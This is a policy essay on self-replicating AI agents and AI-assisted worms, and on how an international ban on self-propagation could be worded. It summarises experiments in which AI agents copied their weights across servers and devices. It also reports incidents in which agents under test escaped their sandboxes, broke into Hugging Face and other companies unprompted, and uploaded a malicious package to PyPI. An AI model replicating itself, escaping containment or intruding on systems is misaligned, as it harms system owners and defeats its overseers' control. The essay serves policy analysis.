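The best-known result is that the share of runs producing a responding copy rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The improvement was in installing the copy, which system administrators would call deployment. The older model, Opus 4, already gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights across in only 8 and produced a responding copy in 2. Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 of the 36 runs it did not refuse, and 29 of those copies responded. A limit on hacking ability alone would have missed this improvement.

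The agents running on Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B, the larger of the two open-weight models in the table, instead of copying themselves, because only the makers of Claude and GPT hold those models' weights. If Opus 4.6 started a worm this way, every step after the first would be limited to Qwen's skill.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack the next server. With Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of runs succeeded against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, again leaving out refusals. If each copy had only one attempt, the chance of completing all three steps would be

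0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. A real worm could try many times. But these rates are a long way from a chain reaction, even against targets chosen to be easy.

In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the first agent one prompt and did not intervene again. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it and its successors broke into three servers, each with a different flaw, and installed a full copy on each. This was one successful run, so it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

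Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, as saying that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. In the experiment, though, people told the agents to copy themselves. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from the tendency to do so, and they measured only the ability. They cite the UK government's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous replication attempts in its own evaluations even as success on replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

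Some AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. A government that wanted a capability limit on self-replication could not simply make these companies' current thresholds binding.

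### Anthropic's tests on household devices

Palisade's copies needed servers with expensive graphics processors, which few machines on the internet have. In a report dated 12 October 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could spread through cheap consumer devices instead. Tom's Hardware describes three experiments, which tested separate parts of the problem.

In one experiment, a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware, from Apple computers to small hobbyist boards. In another, the researchers connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran one 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or short pieces of text) a second, so 100 tokens would take more than four minutes.

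In the third experiment, which tested spreading, the researchers set up eight emulated Android devices on a cloud service and left a control port open on each, with no password. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, directed the copying, which reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that could not have directed the next step. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2.

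That last result seems at odds with Palisade's, in which a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself in a third of its runs. The difference is probably due to the targets. TV boxes are far less suited to running a language model than Palisade's servers, which had powerful processors and plenty of memory and were the kind of machine routinely used for it.

Anthropic therefore showed that a large model outside the network can direct the spread of copies across devices that are open to intrusion. It has only forecast that small models will soon manage this by themselves. Anthropic used the past rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, to project that a model of about 30 billion parameters would become good enough at the end of 2026. Reuters reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, published by The Straits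 Times, that Anthropic expects small models that carry their own weights to follow soon afterwards.

Anyone will soon be able to check the predicted date. It is more precise than the method justifies, because general test scores may not reflect a model's ability to install software on a TV box. A model of 30 billion parameters would also still be too big for one such box.

Speed would remain a problem too. At the rate measured on the TV boxes, Anthropic estimates that setting up the model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter model. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, the size of a large botnet called Kimwolf, would take about 6,300 years of agent time even at the fastest rate. But the copies would work in parallel. If each made one more every 28 hours, a single copy would pass two million after 21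 doublings:

21 × 28 hours = 588 hours, or about 25 days

This assumes that no attempt fails, nobody removes a copy and every device can support one, all of which favour the worm. The reward would also be small, since Anthropic estimates that such a fleet could provide about as much computing power for running models as 40 recent data-centre graphics processors.

### Prepared targets, patching and traffic

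Most security specialists have taken these experiments seriously but do not expect an outbreak soon. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, called Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

Critics most often object that the researchers prepared the targets. Every machine in the Toronto network had a weakness, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Each of Palisade's applications stored a login for the server, which Air and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at the company TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are "messy", with old systems and security tools that get in an attacker's way.

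A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each copy of the Toronto worm attacks ten machines before somebody removes it. With the measured rates of 44% for taking over a machine and 88% for copying to it afterwards, the number of new copies would be

10 × 0.44 × 0.88 ≈ 3.9

and the worm would grow quickly. If only one machine in ten had a weakness that the agent could use, the same ten attacks would produce about 0.39 copies, and the worm would die out. The figure of ten attacks is invented, and a patient worm might make hundreds. But the laboratory results cannot settle which side of that line a real network would fall on, because Guan and colleagues deliberately left out the scarcity of weak machines.

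Guan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network. This is some evidence that agents can cope with messy, real networks, but not that a small self-copying agent can, because ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models and did not copy itself.

Patching is harder to assess. TechTarget notes that the Toronto worm can find only known weaknesses, so in principle an owner who fixes them all is safe. Guan and colleagues reply that owners would have to patch quickly. They set up three extra machines with flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and gave the worm the published advisories. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that received such advisories automatically could attack within hours of publication, while WannaCry came two months after the patch. Papernot adds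 in The Standard that owners often do not install available fixes.

This weakens patching as a defence, but each patch still removes one way in. An agent that fails 56% of its attacks against unprotected machines would presumably fail more often against well-maintained ones. Dividing a network into sections would also help, since a copy of the agent could then reach only a few machines.

The best-supported objection is that copying the model creates visible traffic. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, and Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. Anthropic made a similar point about its own scenario. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that a worm would have to choose between speed and stealth, because sending several gigabytes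 to each new device leaves a noticeable trace.

Air and colleagues give reasons to doubt that companies would detect the copying in time. Companies that work with AI routinely move large models between servers. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which the researchers had not suggested, so the infected machine did not have to send them. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder.

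The Toronto design also reduces the traffic, because only machines with graphics processors need the model. The worm was still easy to spot because it reused passwords and contacted other machines in regular patterns. But its makers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they warn that an attacker could instruct the agent to cover its tracks. The traffic from today's prototypes is therefore encouraging for defenders, but not a reliable guide to what a hostile version would produce.

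### AI help for people who write ordinary worms

Horwitz thinks attackers are more likely, for now, to use AI for parts of an attack, such as choosing an exploit, than to release an AI worm. They could also use AI to write the exploit for a conventional worm like WannaCry. The finished worm would contain no AI and would spread at full speed.

To estimate this risk, Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey rounds ran between July 2025 and January 2026, each with 17 to 21 respondents. The survey compared a world in which AI improved no further with one in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit by working alone for three months with an AI model. By default, the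 model in this scenario was open-weight and had no safeguards.

| Estimate | Effect of the AI scenario |
|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 | Roughly three times higher |
| Total expected damage from worms in 2026 | Two to five times higher, reaching tens of billions of dollars |
| Expected yearly damage from the first major worm, from the risk model | $1 billion to $10 billion higher |

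The first two rows give the medians of the respondents' direct judgements. The third comes from a model that combines separate estimates of how many attackers would be capable, how many would be willing and how much damage they would do. The third figure covers only the first major worm, which may partly explain why it is lower.

Halstead and Righetti present all of these estimates as order-of-magnitude guides. The respondents had read an early version of the report, including its argument that elite exploits are the main obstacle, so their broad agreement with it is not independent confirmation. The estimates also assume that AI has given hackers this ability, which the median expert did not expect until 2031 and the median superforecaster did not expect until 2029.

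Those dates now look too late. During the survey, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. That changed in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti think the scenario has not yet happened because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. They find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would cause it.

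The survey also covers two measures developers could take. They could keep the model on their own servers with safeguards against misuse, or give trusted defenders a four-month head start before releasing the weights. The median respondent thought each measure would reduce the risk, but estimates of how much varied widely. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough, and some noted that skilled attackers could probably get round the safeguards.

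Both measures affect the capability part of the model, as a capability limit would. A conduct ban would have to affect willingness, and the respondents disagreed substantially about how willing states are. Individual hackers regularly launched large worms from 1998 to 2005, and Halstead and Righetti expect many people would do so again if they could get the exploits. A treaty between governments would affect those people only if the governments enforced it at home.

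## Proposed bans and the problem of defining self-propagation

As of late November 2026, no government appears to have proposed a ban on self-propagating AI agents as such. Fei's suggested agreement between the United States and China comes closest, though it would cover only AI-enabled worms used against civilian systems and critical infrastructure. Scientists, campaigners and other policy researchers have proposed rules on related matters, such as AI systems' capabilities, what they may attack and how developers contain them. Small differences in the wording of these rules decide which programs a ban would cover.

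### The existing proposals

The oldest of the proposed bans came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban includes creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". A separate red line would forbid systems that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the statement had 24 signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

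Both lines restrict abilities, so a developer would cross the line on copying by building a model that could copy itself, even if the model never did so. On a strict reading, several open-weight models had crossed it by 2025, since 11 of the 32 systems that Pan and colleagues tested copied themselves without help. The enforcement plan also suits a limit on abilities. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and countries would have to adopt matching rules to gain access to global markets. Senior Chinese officials met the scientists and were enthusiastic about the statement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but they did not commit to it.

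The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, and more than 300 prominent people have signed. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines and a way to enforce them by the end of 2026. The organisers offer sample red lines but endorse none. One would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Another would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate themselves "without explicit human authorization".

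The sample line on release comes closer to a conduct ban than anything else in a widely signed text. But the organisers don't explain what makes a release "uncontrolled", and their list of what the line covers soon returns to abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them. They also class it as a rule on how AI systems behave, separate from rules on how people use them, although people release the agents. The World Economic Forum (2025) makes the same division and gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour to rule out. A rule on use applies to whoever runs the system, while a rule on behaviour has to apply mainly to the developer, who can comply only by changing what the system does or can do, so it easily turns into a capability limit.

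Z.ai, a Beijing company, was one of the organisations that signed the call. It made the GLM-5.2 model used in Anthropic's copying tests, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). Z.ai had not promised to observe any particular line, but its signature shows that the general call settles little about specific models.

In April 2026, Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a rule based on what agents attack. In *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, they warn that autonomous agents could escape their operators' control and prove impossible to shut down. According to Lara Translate's summary of the article, also titled *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, they want the United States and China to agree to ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, along with rules for reporting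 major incidents and shared tools for managing crises. The ban would cover an agent that shut down a power grid without copying itself, but not a worm that spread through millions of television boxes without attacking critical infrastructure.

The fourth proposal is the open letter of 13 October 2026 about AI models able to carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, and the list had grown to 499 within a week. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto experiment, is one of them. The signatories want developers to begin by disconnecting these models from outside networks (air-gapping). They also want an international body to set containment standards for models that need a connection. Developers would report containment failures to that body, which would eventually publish them. Papernot told AFP, in an interview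 published by The Standard, that outsiders currently learn only what developers are willing to release.

These three requests would place duties on organisations that develop, run or test AI models, but none of them would ban worms. They would have little effect on a criminal who builds a worm around a model that anyone can download.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Global Call's organisers asked for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the steps they proposed for that year would end only with a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers launching them. By July they reported six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty states. Offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control came up at every workshop. The organisers reported no agreement among governments on any red line, and there is no sign of one in the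 last weeks of the year.

In September the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each side would use it to notify the other of AI-related threats, Mint reported in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The channel could be valuable during an outbreak, as the fate of Sudduth's 1988 warning suggests, but it doesn't forbid anything.

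Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. Even a written version would hardly restrict worms, because an officer who releases one is involved in the launch, and the worm can then choose thousands of targets without further human involvement.

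The two governments also differ on how much agreement they want. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although Mint also cites a report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations. A ban on one narrow kind of conduct might be easier to square with Trump's opposition to globalist regulation than a regulator for AI models, but neither government has said so.

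Other governments have focused on the models themselves. Canada's AI minister has discussed with his G7 counterparts a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models (Karadeglija, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*). The European Union's technology chief believes the bloc's existing AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

### A first draft

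A ban on self-propagation has to specify what the program copies, whose machines it copies it to, what permission it has, and how much a person decides along the way. A simple version might read:

> Nobody may release an AI agent that makes copies of itself on other people's computers without permission and without human approval.

A simple definition of self-propagation would be enough for a dramatic case, such as an agent that carries its whole model from one server to the next. The definition becomes unclear when the agent leaves part of itself behind, installs something different, or has a person's approval from the beginning.

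### What counts as a copy

An ordinary worm usually copies its own file to another machine. An AI agent consists of model weights, the software that lets the model act, and the instructions it follows, and these can be on different machines.

A definition of self-propagation that required copying the model's weights would leave out one of the most practical ways to build an AI worm. The Toronto worm needs its model only on machines with graphics processors, so 28 of the 33 machines in each test network could never count as infected under that definition, even while they were attacking their neighbours. An attacker could also use a model on a company's servers, and then no infected machine would hold any weights.

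It would also leave out an agent that installs a different model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's tests. The Beijing statement covers new systems as well as exact copies, but only new systems of "similar or greater abilities". Qwen3.5-122B was weaker than Claude at the same task. An attacker could avoid this wording by having the agent install a less capable model, and the worm might still spread.

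A better criterion is whether the installed program is set up to find and enter further machines. If it is, it should count as a copy, even if it differs from the original or relies on a model elsewhere. A program that spreads poorly, as the first version of Code Red did, should still be banned.

This criterion excludes the Anthropic experiment in which GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on each device, because the smaller model could not have directed the next step. News reports still described the experiment as self-replication. If the installed programs don't help find or enter further devices, the result is a botnet built from a central server. Such a botnet may do as much harm as a worm, but defenders can stop its growth by finding and disconnecting the server.

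Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, has a different objection to the label. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he calls it "somewhat of a misnomer", because Anthropic also split a model across several devices, which makes it unlike a worm or virus. He has a point about the word's ordinary meaning. But if a treaty covered only programs that put a complete copy on every machine, an attacker could avoid the ban by splitting the program across ten. If those ten machines together are set up to take over another ten, the ban should treat them as one copy.

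Instructions are the hardest part to classify. A chain letter asks its readers to pass it on, which nobody would want a cyber treaty to forbid. The Morris II prompt was also only text, but it made email assistants pass it on without their owners deciding to. It seems reasonable for a ban to cover text that software acts on and spreads, but not text that a person reads and chooses to forward.

### Shai-Hulud, a worm without an AI agent

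Shai-Hulud spread in September 2025 through npm, a public library from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. When somebody installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for passwords and access tokens, which let programs log in to services. The worm posted what it found on a public website. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it used the token to release infected versions of other packages that the same programmer maintained. People who installed those packages then spread it further. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages, and a larger wave followed in November.

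Shai-Hulud, WannaCry and NotPetya followed fixed scripts, so the first draft would not cover them. Limiting a ban to AI agents makes sense if the aim is to stop a new danger before states depend on it, but it leads to arguments about how much AI a worm must contain to be covered. Bailey points out that Mirai, a botnet that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, could already run on many types of device, from routers to cameras, but people had to prepare it for each new type. An AI worm might do some of that work itself and carry ready-made attacks for the rest.

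A ban on every self-propagating program avoids this argument. Analysts would only have to show that a program spread, which is easier than showing that a language model chose the attack, especially if the model ran on a server they never found. But states would have to give up more.

Shai-Hulud also shows why a ban should require permission for the spreading itself, and should not accept permission obtained by theft or deception. npm accepted the infected packages because they arrived with valid tokens, and programmers chose to install them, so in a narrow technical sense everyone involved had given permission. But the programmers had agreed to install a package, not to let a hidden program publish more infected packages in their name. The judges in the Morris case reasoned similarly about the mail program he had misused.

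Each new infection also depended on somebody, or an automated system, installing a package. Under the common distinction between worms and viruses, one could argue that Shai-Hulud was not a worm. But the programmer who installed an infected package did not know that doing so would spread the infection. A ban should therefore disregard victims' unwitting actions and depend on whether the attacker, or anyone working with the attacker, chose each new machine.

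### Two incidents without a second generation

The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test called ExploitGym, which asks AI agents to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* adds that nobody had told them to do this, that they also hacked other companies, and that they were on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed.

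dpa-AFX describes a swarm of more than 1,200 agents that communicated through hidden message boards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a more exact account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), where it finds that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. These numbers suggest an outbreak, but OpenAI had started the agents itself as part of its testing. Public accounts do not describe the agents setting up copies on Hugging Face's machines that went on to attack others. The swarm was large because the test was large.

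The breach prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies because a testing partner's environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, Python's equivalent of npm. The package ran on 15 systems before it was removed. InfoCom notes that two of the affected companies learned of the intrusions from Anthropic.

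The upload resembles a step in Shai-Hulud's cycle, but public accounts do not mention the PyPI package publishing further packages or installing an agent. The single upload reached 15 machines, which did not spread it further. If those machines had searched for tokens and published more infected packages, the same mistake would have started a worm.

The table compares possible wordings, assuming in each case that the machines' owners have not agreed.

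| Case | The agent copies its own weights | The agent copies its own software | A program installs anything set up to spread further | An AI agent breaks into machines or plants code on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm copy that uses a model elsewhere | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Agent that installs a different model with its own software | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
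| Shai-Hulud | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Package uploaded by Claude Mythos 5 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Hugging Face attack | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Wording that covers any program set up to spread further picks out the three cases in which infected machines infect others. The broadest wording includes the two testing incidents, but it amounts to a ban on hacking by AI agents. It would forbid a single, targeted break-in by an intelligence agency and still miss Shai-Hulud.

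A ban on self-propagating agents would leave out two of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 because it targets the danger of a worm's growth. The developer could stop both incidents at their source by ending the tests, whereas a worm can keep spreading after its author has shut down their own systems. The open letter's containment rules suit the two incidents better. Rosen and Kraprayoon's ban would apply to the Hugging Face attack only if an AI platform counted as critical infrastructure, which is doubtful.

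### Permission from owners and choices by operators

Much legitimate software copies itself. A company's backup program may install itself on every new computer that joins the network, and a busy website may start extra copies of its software on more servers without anyone choosing which servers to use. AI systems that run on many servers also need this kind of automatic copying. Under the Beijing statement, an AI agent that restored itself from a backup after a crash would need a person's approval and assistance each time.

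The owner's permission separates these programs from worms. A company that buys backup software has agreed to run it on its computers, as the researchers at Xerox had agreed to run the worm on theirs. "Owner" is slightly inaccurate, because Palisade rented the machines for its chain of copies from cloud companies. Whoever controls a machine should be able to give permission, as long as the copying stays within the part they have rented. Good intentions do not replace permission, so the ban would still cover Welchia, which patched machines without permission.

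The Beijing statement and the Global Call refer to human approval or authorisation but do not specify who must give it. A criminal who orders an agent to copy itself across the internet has approved the copying. For copying to be acceptable, the people who control the receiving machines have to approve it.

The attacker's own decisions matter for a different reason. If a person selects every machine, the result is an ordinary series of break-ins, which existing criminal law already covers. It is also far slower. Suppose that an operator needs 30 seconds to consider each machine. To approve the 230,000 machines that WannaCry infected in about seven hours, the operator would need

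230,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 1,917 hours

or about 80 days without sleep. Approving a list of 10,000 addresses with one click would provide no such brake, and neither would approving the launch alone. The wording should therefore require an individual decision about each machine.

With these changes, the draft becomes:

> Nobody may release a program that installs itself, or any other program set up to spread the same way, on computers whose controllers have not consented, unless a person has individually chosen each computer.

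An explanatory note would have to add that a program can count as a copy even if it uses a model hosted elsewhere or runs in parts on several machines. It would also have to state that permission obtained by deception does not count. States that wanted a narrower treaty could replace "a program" with "an AI agent", but they would then have to define that term.

### Possession, release and testing

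A possession ban works best for things that are rare and easy to recognise. The parts of an AI worm are mostly ordinary: an open-weight model that can also help an office worker write letters, tools for logging in to other machines, and instructions. An owner could keep the parts separately and combine them in minutes, so inspectors who found them would have to prove what the owner meant to do. The Global Call's sample line on self-replication would avoid that problem by applying to the model itself, but it could then forbid developing any model that can copy itself with suitable software.

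Many people also possess worms for good reasons or by accident. Investigators could trace Stuxnet to five companies only because Symantec had collected copies of it. Every victim of a worm has a copy, often without knowing it. Exemptions would have to cover antivirus companies, police and victims as well as researchers, and anyone developing a weapon could easily use the researchers' exemption as cover.

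A release ban needs few exemptions because those groups have no reason to release a worm. Its main difficulty is accidental release. The testers in Anthropic's case thought they were working in a closed environment, and some of the Fudan systems copied themselves without being told to. If the ban covered only deliberate release, a state could describe any outbreak as a failed experiment. The ban should therefore also apply to people who run such a program without reasonable precautions against its escape.

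Rules on testing would specify those precautions. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the open letter's signatories call some of the recent failures "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who did not sign, also sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. People who disagree about the larger risks of AI might therefore still agree on how to run a test. Besides the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta confirmed a similar breach after a similar mistake, and Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test.

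These rules would have to cover more than worms. ExploitGym tested whether agents could write attacks, so a rule for tests of self-propagating programs would not have applied to it. The open letter covers all models that can carry out cyberattacks, including the systems defenders use to find flaws.

Air-gapping would also have ruled out Palisade's chain of copies across four countries, even though the researchers had rented every machine it was meant to enter. An exception could allow tests over the internet if the testers control every machine. But the exception would work only if testers knew which machines their agents could reach, and Anthropic's testing partner was wrong about that.

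## Whether states would give up spreading cyber weapons

A state that accepted a ban on release would give up only programs that choose and infect machines by themselves, and would keep its hackers, exploits and targeted break-ins. The argument that it would lose little is good, but it is stronger for peacetime than for war, and AI could weaken it.

### Why the promise looks cheap

A worm exposes its sender to risks that a targeted break-in mostly avoids. Stuxnet spread to more than 155 countries despite its safeguards, and NotPetya damaged companies in Russia, the state widely blamed for it. Every infected machine can give analysts a copy to take apart, so the sender of a worm that spreads widely soon loses the use of its exploits. Such a worm also angers bystanders, as the condemnations of NotPetya showed.

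Halstead and Righetti also argue that building a destructive worm takes up people and exploits that a state could use for spying, which states tolerate in practice. Most states seldom want to cause as much damage as possible, and those that do often have more effective means, such as missiles.

Worms have also been a poor way to raise money. WannaCry brought in about $250,000. North Korea, the state usually blamed for it, took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one targeted attack and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in another. WannaCry's payment system was faulty, and a better one would have earned more, but a worm's author would still have to negotiate with thousands of small victims instead of a few rich ones.

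Criminals have run into the same problem. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected about ten million machines, far more than its makers intended. It attracted so much attention that the Ukrainian group behind it never used the resulting botnet for a major attack.

Military planners also have reasons to prefer weapons that hit chosen targets. *Red Kraken*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wargame that CSIS ran with members of Congress in July 2026. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations played China in a crisis over Taiwan. It attacked West Coast ports first, then the software and services that connect shippers with the ports, and finally the data that AI tools use to schedule cargo. The aim was to delay American forces by a few days while the US government was still working out whether a war had begun.

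A worm that spread unpredictably would be a poor fit for such a plan, since it could hit China's own ports and leave little doubt that an attack was under way. But the game is weak evidence about worms, because players divided tokens among ten listed areas of attack and releasing a worm was not one of the choices.

### What states have done since 2017

Halstead and Righetti write that Russia has deployed no worm since NotPetya, and that they know of no other state that has. The SolarWinds campaign, one of the best-known operations since then, fits this claim. Russian spies chose by hand which of their thousands of potential victims to enter, and no program spread by itself from one victim to the next.

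The attack on the satellite company Viasat also worked without a worm. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the network Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Thousands of wind turbines in Germany lost their remote connection. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

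The Viasat attack supports the view that a state can do without worms, since the attackers got all the reach they wanted through one central system. A ban on propagation would also do little for bystanders in such a case, because it would have allowed the attack that made the German turbines lose their connection.

HermeticWizard is evidence against the claim that states stopped deploying worms after NotPetya. The Slovak security company ESET found this worm in Ukraine and dated its use to 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion. It copied itself to other machines on the same local network using Windows management and file-sharing tools, then started a program that wiped their disks. ESET did not name the attacker, but Russia is the obvious suspect.

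HermeticWizard was a much more limited worm than NotPetya. It contacted only addresses inside the local network, and ESET found the disk-wiper on hundreds of machines in at least five Ukrainian organisations. That restriction alone would not have kept it in Ukraine, because a company's internal network can cross borders, as Maersk's did. Starting it in only a few organisations probably did more to contain it.

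Since 2017, states have therefore shown restraint about worms that spread around the world, but less about self-propagation itself. The draft ban in the previous section would forbid HermeticWizard, because nobody chose each machine it spread to. The ban would take a useful tool away from an army that has broken into an enemy ministry and wants to wipe every computer there before the defenders react.

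States' restraint does not prove that they have accepted a norm against using worms. Halstead and Righetti suggest that the backlash against NotPetya may have made states less willing to use them, but the two also mention that states may lack the technical capacity or want to keep strong exploits for espionage. Restraint should last if states fear the backlash, but it may end if they are saving scarce exploits and AI systems become able to write new ones easily.

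### What the forecasts say about willingness

In the second round of Halstead and Righetti's survey, respondents estimated the chance that at least one attacker of each kind would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if it could.

| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 85% | 85% | 99% |
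| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Everyone agrees about individuals, because there are so many that at least one would almost certainly be willing to spread cyber weapons. Estimates for the strongest states differ by a factor of twelve. Only four experts answered this round, so one person could have changed their median substantially. The experts' answers for every type of attacker ranged from nearly zero to more than 60%.

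Halstead and Righetti base their own figure for the strongest states partly on the historical record, which contains one such worm, NotPetya, in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023:

1 / 26 ≈ 4% a year

One event in 26 years gives only a very rough estimate of the yearly chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 20%. The experts' estimate of 35% is above even that wide range, so they presumably think conditions have changed.

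War makes a large difference even to the low estimates. In one of their calculations, Halstead and Righetti assume a 20% to 50% chance that a leading cyber power would use a destructive worm in a war with another. A government that thought the same could give up little by signing a ban in peacetime, but the ban would prohibit a weapon it might want in a war. The question also covered only worms that damage data, and a government that would never release one like NotPetya might still want to be able to release one that sabotages equipment, as Stuxnet did.

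### Reasons to keep the option

The best reason for states to keep cyber weapons that spread by themselves is that some targets are isolated, such as the controllers that Stuxnet had to reach. No operator could have approved each step of the worm's route, because nobody outside the plant could see where it was. A government that expects to face such a target again, perhaps a weapons plant, could not easily replace this kind of weapon if it gave it up.

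An attacker can also lose contact with a program that started out connected. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, describes the same problem for defenders. Kott, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, expects an enemy in a major war to jam communications, and forces to keep radio silence to avoid detection. People would then often be unable to control software on a vehicle, so an agent there would have to fight intruding malware alone. Kott would let such agents copy themselves only to friendly computers, under strict conditions, and a ban on spreading without the owner's consent would allow this. But the same argument for autonomy applies to an agent inside an enemy's network, where the owner would not have consented.

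Weaker states have less to lose from releasing a worm. North Korea has few systems connected to the internet, so a worm that spread back there would do little damage, and its government is already under heavy sanctions, so it has less reason to fear new ones. But it has to consider China, because a stray worm could easily reach Chinese computers. Blowback is a much stronger deterrent for a small country with a modern, connected economy.

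Some governments might also want a spreading agent as a deterrent. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut it off from its networks. Dubber and Lazar think this would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

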